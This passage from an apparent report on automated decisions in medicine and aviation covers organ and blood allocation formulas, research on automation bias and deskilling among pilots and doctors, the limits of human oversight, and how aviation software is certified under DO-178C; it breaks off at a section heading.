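A computer could apply parts of this table. For example, it could estimate from past operations whether a hip replacement has a 20% chance of needing two units. Judging what is "life-threatening" would be much harder, because that depends on how the patient looks, what other illnesses they have and what else the doctors can try. Somebody has to put each patient in a category before the plan can be applied.

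Canada's national plan uses the same colours and also postpones planned operations first. If there isn't enough blood even for everyone who is bleeding heavily, the plan calls for a triage team to decide who gets it, so that the doctor at the bedside doesn't have to refuse a patient alone. The team gives low priority to people who are very unlikely to survive even with a massive transfusion. English guidance published in 2020 adapted this approach.

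Such a team is necessary because doctors normally keep treating the patient in front of them, and neither matching software nor stock forecasts indicate when to stop. If a patient has already received 20 units, another ten might save that patient, or might save three others who need only a few units each.

England has used the amber phase twice. NHS Blood and Transplant declared the first amber alert in October 2022, when its group O stocks had fallen below two days' supply. In a board paper, it blamed staff vacancies and illness among staff and donors. The second alert came in July 2024, after the attack on Synnovis had increased demand for group O. Both times, people at the blood service declared the alert, hospitals' emergency groups worked out how to save blood, and surgeons and transfusion specialists then decided which operations to postpone. Immunodeficiency UK's *The Future of Blood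 in a Changing World Event Report* (2025) says that critically low stocks in 2022 and 2023 led to delays in care.

The written plans cover the blood service too. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Please update your LIMS with platelet component barcodes* allows the service to issue platelets with a five-day shelf life as a temporary measure during a red alert, or if one seems likely within seven days. People wrote this rule in advance, as they do for electronic issue, but they also decide when this one applies.

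After the 2022 alert, the health department asked the blood service to plan either to hold an extra day's stock of red cells or to be able to collect up to about 5,000 more units a week. Hospitals have also worked to use less blood. NBTC's *RCPath Award* (2026) credits a partnership between the blood service and the National Blood Transfusion Committee with reducing demand, partly through better use of tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding in surgery. Reducing demand probably helps patients more than a cleverer rationing rule would, because nobody has to go without.

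Some projects could bring software closer to choosing between patients. A German project, AutoPiLoT, aims to use AI to allocate blood products to individual patients by predicting their needs (FH Dortmund's *About the project*). In June 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant began a 12-month study of an algorithm that finds more closely matched blood for people with sickle cell disease (Digital Health's *NHSBT study to use AI and genomic data for blood matching*, 2026). Such matching can unintentionally affect which patients get priority. If only one unit in stock has a rare combination of antigens, giving it to the patient it suits best leaves none for the next patient who needs it.

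### A formula that does rank patients

Donated livers are a better example than blood of a computer deciding who gets scarce treatment. Since March 2018, a national scheme in the UK has used a formula to rank patients for most livers donated by adults after brain death. The most urgent patients, who may have only days to live, come first under separate rules. For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every other possible recipient on the main list, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

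The score is the difference between two predictions. One is how much of the next five years the patient would live through with this liver, and the other is how much they would live through if they stayed on the waiting list. In mathematical terms:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

S₁(t) is the probability that the patient is still alive t years after a transplant, and S₀(t) is the same probability without one. The area under each curve is the average time lived within the five years. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and seven about the donor.

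A doctor or patient can still turn down the liver, and the offer then moves on, but they don't choose who gets it next. The formula therefore has much more influence than a program that proposes an ambulance, since a dispatcher can pick a different one.

Critics said the score disadvantaged younger patients. Attia and colleagues modelled the score in a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* and found that younger adults tended to score lower than older adults with similar liver disease. Narayanan and colleagues, computer scientists who examined the scheme the same year, blamed much of this on the five-year limit.

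Suppose a 60-year-old would live through 1.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.1 with one. The score is the difference, 2.6 years. A 30-year-old with the same disease is stronger and would live through 3.0 years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, for a score of 1.6, so the older patient gets the liver. Even if a transplant guaranteed that the younger patient would survive all five years, that patient's score would rise only to 2.0.

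Suppose the formula counted 30 years instead. The older patient might gain 11 years from the transplant and the younger one 19, so the younger patient would rank higher. These figures are invented, but the real formula also gives no credit for any year after the fifth, and most of what a young person gains from a new liver comes after that.

Some patients with liver cancer had a different complaint. The formula predicts survival without a transplant largely from blood tests of liver function, which can look fairly good while a tumour grows. If it overestimates how long these patients would survive without a transplant, it underestimates how much they would gain from one. The tumour may then grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile.

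NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defended it, saying it sends livers to the patients who stand to gain most and so reduces deaths on the waiting list. That and the critics' point about age can both be true, because a scheme that prevents as many deaths as possible within five years will favour people who are likely to die soon, and many of them are older. Extending the limit would help younger patients but make the predictions less reliable, because 20-year survival is known only for people who had their transplants at least 20 years ago.

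This system applies fixed rules, even though the weights came from data. People chose to measure benefit as years of life, up to a maximum of five, and a committee of clinicians and lay members advises on changes. Publishing the formula allowed outsiders to find the age effect, but it took them about six years. A patient who never received an offer would have had little chance of working out why.

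### Matching kidneys by committee and computer

Software does even more in kidney exchanges. A patient whose relative is willing to donate but incompatible can swap donors with another pair in the same position. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that exchanges in the United States, the UK and the Netherlands have used algorithms because finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand. A committee assigns a weight to each possible transplant. The algorithm then finds the combination of swaps with the highest total weight in which no donor gives more than one kidney.

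Suppose one patient has blood group A and a group B donor, and two others each have blood group B and a group A donor. Only one of the group B patients can swap donors with the first patient. Either swap produces two transplants, so if all the weights are equal, an arbitrary detail of how the software searches may determine which patient is left out.

Freedman and colleagues tried to replace this accident with public opinion. They asked 289 people online to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons. The researchers turned the answers into weights, but used them only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. In simulations, the order of preference could greatly raise or lower the chance of a kidney for patients whose combination of blood groups was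 hard to match, but the exact weights mattered little once that order was fixed. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and said that designing a real scheme would require consulting doctors, patients and policy-makers.

### A kidney system that hands over some cases

A study published in October 2026 is about kidneys from donors who have died. In the United States, an organisation offers each kidney to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, often because they deteriorated while hospitals turned them down one after another. The organisation can depart from this order and offer the kidney to somebody likely to accept it quickly, but this passes over people who have waited longer.

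Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to recommend when to do that. It estimates p, the probability that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. Keeping a kidney in the normal order has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it may go to waste. Taking it out of order has an expected cost of βp, where β is the cost of passing over people unnecessarily, relative to the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue. The normal order is the better choice when:

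p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance falls below that threshold, so it would leave the normal order. If β were 1, the threshold would be one-half and the same kidney would stay. Data cannot determine the right value of β, because β represents how much fairness to give up for a better chance of using the organ.

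The system then checks whether its estimate of p is precise enough to decide the case. Two models, both built from readable rules about the donor, each give a range for p. If the whole range is on one side of two-thirds, the model recommends an action. Otherwise it abstains. The system decides the case if both models agree or if only one abstains. If both abstain, or if they disagree, it refers the decision about the kidney to a reviewer.

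On 21,574 kidneys from past years, the rules settled 93.5% of cases and handed over the other 6.5%. They recommended faster placement for 1,920 of 2,738 reasonably good kidneys that hospitals had discarded. Pollack and colleagues project a lower share, 43.9%, for discarded kidneys of every quality, which would be about 3,700 of the 8,418 that went unused in 2023. The system would have flagged these kidneys, but nobody knows how many of them a patient would have accepted.

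Judging by its error rates, the system would also have wrongly taken about 2,400 kidneys out of the normal order when one of the first 100 offers would have succeeded. Each of these errors would have bypassed people near the top of the list for no benefit.

The system also doesn't always hand over the hardest cases. The range for p describes a group of similar kidneys, not the individual kidney on offer. For one group, the range was 50% to 66%, which is entirely below two-thirds, so the system recommends taking these kidneys out of order without handing them over, although at least half would probably have gone to a patient in the usual way. When only one of the two models recommended an action, the system was right about 57% to 61% of the time, while the reviewer was right 70% of the time on the kidneys the system handed over.

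That reviewer was another machine-learning model, so the study can't show whether doctors would do better on these cases or how they would use the time saved on the others. The researchers also excluded donors whose kidneys had already been allocated out of order, so they tested the system mainly on kidneys that had followed the usual process.

Past decisions are a doubtful guide, because hospitals may have refused kidneys that would have worked well. The researchers asked an AI agent to compare 113 of the learned rules with medical papers, which was possible only because the rules were readable. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with sudden kidney damage, and recent studies suggest that such donors' kidneys can do well after a transplant. No doctor has yet confirmed the agent's recommendations.

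Pollack and colleagues' system only identifies kidneys that should be offered outside the normal order. Someone would still have to choose who gets each one, and earlier studies have found socioeconomic differences among the recipients of such kidneys. The researchers leave a fair method of choosing for future work.

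## Can human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

A person monitoring an automated system can help only if they have a sign that something is wrong, enough time to respond, and the skill and authority to respond correctly. The pilots of Air France 447 had the authority but didn't recognise the stall, and the 737 MAX crews had very little time. In London in 1992, ambulance dispatchers knew how to correct the computer's errors, but managers had taken away their means of doing so.

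The chances of meeting these conditions multiply:

P(correction) = P(sign) × P(time) × P(skill) × P(authority)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four are 90%, the overseer corrects about 66% of failures. If only one failure in ten leaves enough time, the overseer can correct at most 10%, however good the training.

An overseer can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and the overseer catches 60 of those. If the overseer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 139. Oversight reduces the number of errors here only if the overseer wrongly changes fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions (60 / 9,900). This limit gets lower as the machine makes fewer errors.

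### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation makes the overseer's job harder. She pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of others, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Her main examples were industrial plants, though she also drew on aircraft cockpits.

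Automation gives operators less of the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

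A person taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within seconds has to act before gaining that understanding.

Watching for rare failures is hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can detect failures, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't reliably keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

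Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that makes decisions faster than they can and weighs more factors. The person can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person's judgement should prevail.

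She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. She also suggested designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

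Her paper is mostly argument, and the half-hour limit comes from very dull laboratory tasks. A pilot who also talks to controllers and checks fuel may stay alert for longer. Later experiments have tested several of her claims, with mixed results.

### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

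Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

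The researchers told the aided group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt at six events and a wrong instruction at six others. On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the events without a prompt, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

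Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it raised the average number of correct responses from 71.9 to 83.0, which outweighed the errors it caused. The aid would improve the total score as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events, assuming people trusted it to the same degree and its failures were evenly split between silence and wrong advice.

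But the total score weights every event equally. If one of the missed events would have destroyed the aircraft, five more correct button presses on other events would not make up for it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design, but the participants were students who had only minutes of practice and nothing at stake. Their aid failed far more often than an airliner's warning systems should. A more reliable system would mislead people less often, but it might make them check it even less.

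### Which skills airline pilots keep

Professional pilots have the training that those students lacked, but long use of automation may weaken parts of it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The second pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and carried out routine requests, but gave no help with problems.

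Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls, switched off. Even so, most of the pilots scanned the instruments and handled the aircraft well. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying as a little rusty.

The pilots' ability to think ahead of the aircraft had declined more. With the navigation computer off, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. The pilots could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they made most of their serious errors because they didn't check where they were on the chart and what had to happen next.

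The researchers also created instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings for them. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the signs of trouble but struggled to work out what they meant.

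Inattention may explain part of this. The pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56.

Sixteen pilots are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation. The study is therefore better evidence of which skills were weak than of how much automation had weakened them.

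### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A Polish study did compare examinations from before and after AI was introduced. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without AI, from about the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after.

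The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the lower detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, different patients and the season as possibilities. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma for the later patients.

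Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall. The study included 795 examinations before AI and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors may have looked less carefully simply because they were examining many more patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

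"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have lost much of their skill in three months. They may have started to wait for the software's markings and kept some of that habit when the software was off. The clinical harm is also uncertain, because colonoscopies found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate in both periods.

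A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between their first and last rates was not statistically significant after adjustment.

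Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any change in the Norwegians' habits could have faded. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. They also argued that randomised trials will exaggerate AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison groups use AI on other days and look less carefully without it. In these trials, doctors using AI find adenomas in about eight more patients per hundred. If the comparison groups' detection rate had fallen by six points, as it did in the Polish study, only two of those eight points would be a real gain.

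### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than a wrong button prompt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

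Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received faulty advice in half their cases scored about 73%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The loss on the faulty cases alone was probably about twice that, or 28 points. The doctors could ignore the advice and had no urgent patient waiting, so they had more time and authority than most overseers do.

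The trial was small, and no competent hospital would keep using a model that was wrong half the time. In practice errors would be rarer, which would reduce the total harm but might also make doctors less watchful.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, summarises related trials. In one, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Adding a doctor to a capable system therefore doesn't guarantee that the doctor will correct more errors than they introduce.

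Doctors can partly tell good AI answers from bad ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' trust in AI output with its accuracy. The counts imply that doctors trusted one model's answers in about 245 cases, where 67 answers were wrong, and distrusted them in about 70, where 37 were right. The model was correct in 73% of the cases where they trusted it and 53% of those where they didn't. Had they rejected every answer they distrusted, they would have discarded slightly more right answers than wrong ones. They made fewer such mistakes with a second system, which used tools whose results they could verify.

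### Giving the overseer something else to look at

An overseer with independent information can check a machine's answer without relying on the machine. Pathologists who read tissue samples with AI, for example, can still examine the sample themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the researchers' strict definition, pathologists adopted the wrong prediction to their detriment in only 12 of these.

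That is 10% of the wrong predictions, far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. But the measure leaves out cases that a pathologist would have got wrong anyway, and the trial didn't test what happened without the sample. The students also had independent gauges, which they knew were always accurate, but they often ignored them. Independent information seems to help most when checking it is part of the job, or when a computer makes the comparison, as it does with a patient's old and new blood groups.

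### A second person

Cross-checks between people should help if their mistakes are independent. If each of two people misses 40% of failures, they will both miss only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If both rely on the same alarm and it stays silent, they may both miss nearly the full 40%.

Skitka tested this with another 144 students, who used a similar aid alone or in pairs. Across the experiment, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not reduce missed events.

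The co-pilots in this experiment had to solve multiplication problems while they watched, and none of the pairs had trained as a crew. Airline crews learn to divide tasks and challenge each other, so the experiment shows only that adding a second person is not enough. An off-duty pilot helped save the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash, but one case can't show how often an extra person succeeds.

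Aircraft manufacturers had proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, which would let airlines carry smaller crews on long flights. A more distant proposal was to have only one pilot for the whole flight. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot fly alone during the cruise would be as safe as having two at the controls.

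The researchers noted that a lone pilot in a current cockpit might fall ill or fall asleep, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would sometimes need to use the toilet. The resting pilot could come back to help, but people think poorly for some time after waking. Air France 447 left its safe flight envelope in less than a minute, so help that arrived after several minutes would sometimes be too late.

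EASA concluded that flights with one pilot in the cockpit haven't been proven as safe as flights with two, but they wouldn't necessarily crash more often. Better systems might detect an unconscious pilot and cross-check the actions of a conscious one. The accident record can't settle the question because it comes from flights with two pilots.

### Practice without the system

The case for practising without automation is strongest for skills that people can measure directly. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in simulators. Pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately, and recent practice mattered more than time since flight school. But pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra practice would make the others equally accurate.

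The type of practice probably matters more than the amount for learning to diagnose faults. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggested that airlines might be rehearsing a few familiar failures. Practice with unexpected combinations of failures would be closer to what an overseer faces.

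Medicine has begun to discuss similar training. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduled periods with AI switched off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. They thought some shift in skills was acceptable if doctors used the freed attention well, for example to inspect more of the bowel. No trial has yet shown that periods without AI preserve detection rates. Patients examined during these periods might also lose the benefit of AI, so simulation may be fairer where it is realistic enough.

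Beginners may need a different mix of work with and without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six doctors. A trainee could learn what an adenoma looks like from the software's markings, even though the same tool makes an expert less attentive.

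### Fewer false alarms and clear rules

False alarms take up overseers' time and can lead them to ignore real ones. In the Copenhagen trial, most alerts were false, and the alerts changed little about how dispatchers acted. Dispatchers may have learned to ignore them, but the trial did not vary the false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether fewer false alarms would have helped.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope with false alerts better than the theory suggests. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied 495 warnings that aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before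 the alert came. A false warning does less damage when people can quickly check it.

Lowering a whole system's sensitivity also causes it to miss more real dangers, so it makes sense to start by removing alarms that carry no information, such as collision warnings about parked aircraft.

When a person and a machine disagree, a clear rule about which to obey saves time. After the Überlingen collision, international rules told pilots to follow the collision avoidance system over the controller. Since then, no two airliners with working systems appear to have collided because of such a conflict, but these collisions were already so rare that we can't measure the rule's effect from the record. The argument for the rule is therefore that the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions.

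The same rule would be dangerous for a system that makes frequent mistakes or can't detect its own bad data. If hospitals had told the doctors in Qazi's trial to always follow the advice, the results would have been worse. A rule to obey the machine needs evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person in that situation, and a defined exception for known faults.

### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

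Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that oversight rules can do harm even when everybody follows them. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and the evidence he reviewed suggested that people often can't provide the oversight required. Even when the oversight doesn't protect the people affected, a government can cite it to justify adopting a system that is too unreliable or unfair to use, and to deflect criticism of that system.

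Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Students in Skitka's automation bias experiment followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about this tendency, but they still followed more than two in five. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had far more training and were still misled.

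One reply is that human oversight sometimes works, and that dropping the requirement would leave people with even less protection. The pathologists resisted most wrong predictions, and medical staff catch many errors before blood reaches a patient. A weak check may also be worth having if it takes little time or money and rarely overturns correct decisions.

Green's proposal partly accepts this, though he did not want governments to let algorithms run unsupervised. He wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the overseer. But a short test may not reveal how people behave after a year of correct answers from the algorithm, so the agency would have to keep testing, perhaps by occasionally inserting known errors where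 they can't hurt anyone.

### The moral crumple zone

Poor oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447, in which operators faced confusing information, partly because of other people's design choices.

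A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits the pattern. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's weak safety management and poor supervision of its drivers. The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact but did not classify her correctly, and Uber had not designed it to alert the driver. The company had also recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

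One objection to Elish is that operators are sometimes at fault. Uber's driver had agreed to watch the road, and unlike slow reactions, looking at a phone is avoidable. If overseers could never be blamed, some might stop paying attention. But this doesn't excuse a company that relies on one person to do something people are known to do badly. Operators and designers can share responsibility, and each one's share should depend on what they could realistically have done.

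Research on pilots gives limited support to the idea that accountability makes people check automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to increase accountability experimentally, performance did not change significantly. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful people to begin with, and the prospect of blame may do little to make others check more.

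## How much proof is required before such a system is used?

Regulators also want evidence that a system is safe before it enters service, because people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes in time. They ask for far more evidence in aviation than in ambulance dispatch. The difference is partly reasonable, because slow decisions are easier to test than fast ones, but no regulator seems to have worked out what rate of harm is acceptable for dispatch software.

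### One catastrophe in a billion hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how makers of large aircraft can meet the American rule on equipment failures. Engineers list the ways each system could fail, judge how bad each failure would be, and show that the worse failures are less likely.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
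| Major | Much smaller margins, a heavier workload for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde. They took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left one in 10 million hours for all such faults together. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

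(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of a particular catastrophic failure at about one in ten for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes in that time.

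In addition to the one-in-a-billion figure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. The 737 MAX's MCAS could act on one faulty sensor because Boeing assumed pilots would respond in time, and so rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic. The 2024 guidance, which follows an instruction from Congress about documenting pilots' response times, tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it soon enough. According to the guidance, nobody can yet calculate the probability of a crew's error, so the one-in-a-billion figure often depends partly on a judgement about how crews will respond.

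### What DO-178C demands

Failure-rate calculations work best for parts that wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out. A software fault is present from the start and causes an error when certain inputs arrive. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners doesn't cover software faults. For those, regulators accept evidence that a company followed DO-178C, an industry standard for developing and checking aircraft software.

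DO-178C has five levels, based on how much damage a software failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26. At Level A, the developers write down what the software must do, turn that into a detailed design and then into code, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They derive the tests from the requirements. For many of the objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

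The developers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are still up. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps up? | Warning? |
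|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two rows shows that height matters. The first and third rows show that the wheels matter, and the last two show that the flaps do. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but this method can need as few as 21 tests. If the tests never reach some code, the developers have to add a test, explain the code or remove it.

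These checks test whether the software matches its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. The rule that let false data through on Qantas flight 72 was a flaw in the design, so code that followed the design perfectly would still have pushed the plane's nose down.

DO-178C doesn't convert the 71 objectives into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available prediction methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* proposes a different link between the objectives and safety. On this theory, meeting them raises confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then:

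P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Over a very large number of flights, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays constant. If p is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over the whole life of a fleet. Flight tests and early service can then show that the software is unlikely to have a fault that appears often.

Justifying the 99% is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n projects that used it. Someone with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). That is about 95% after 20 successes, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99%. Few companies have completed 98 similar projects, and fewer could show that all the resulting programs were free of dangerous faults.

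In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler report that a British regulator admitted nobody could fully verify the A320's software. The aircraft entered service anyway and has built up a good safety record. The FAA similarly says it keeps the Concorde figures because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. A good service record is a strong argument for continuing with the same methods, but a much weaker one for software developed in a different way.

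### Why testing can't supply the proof

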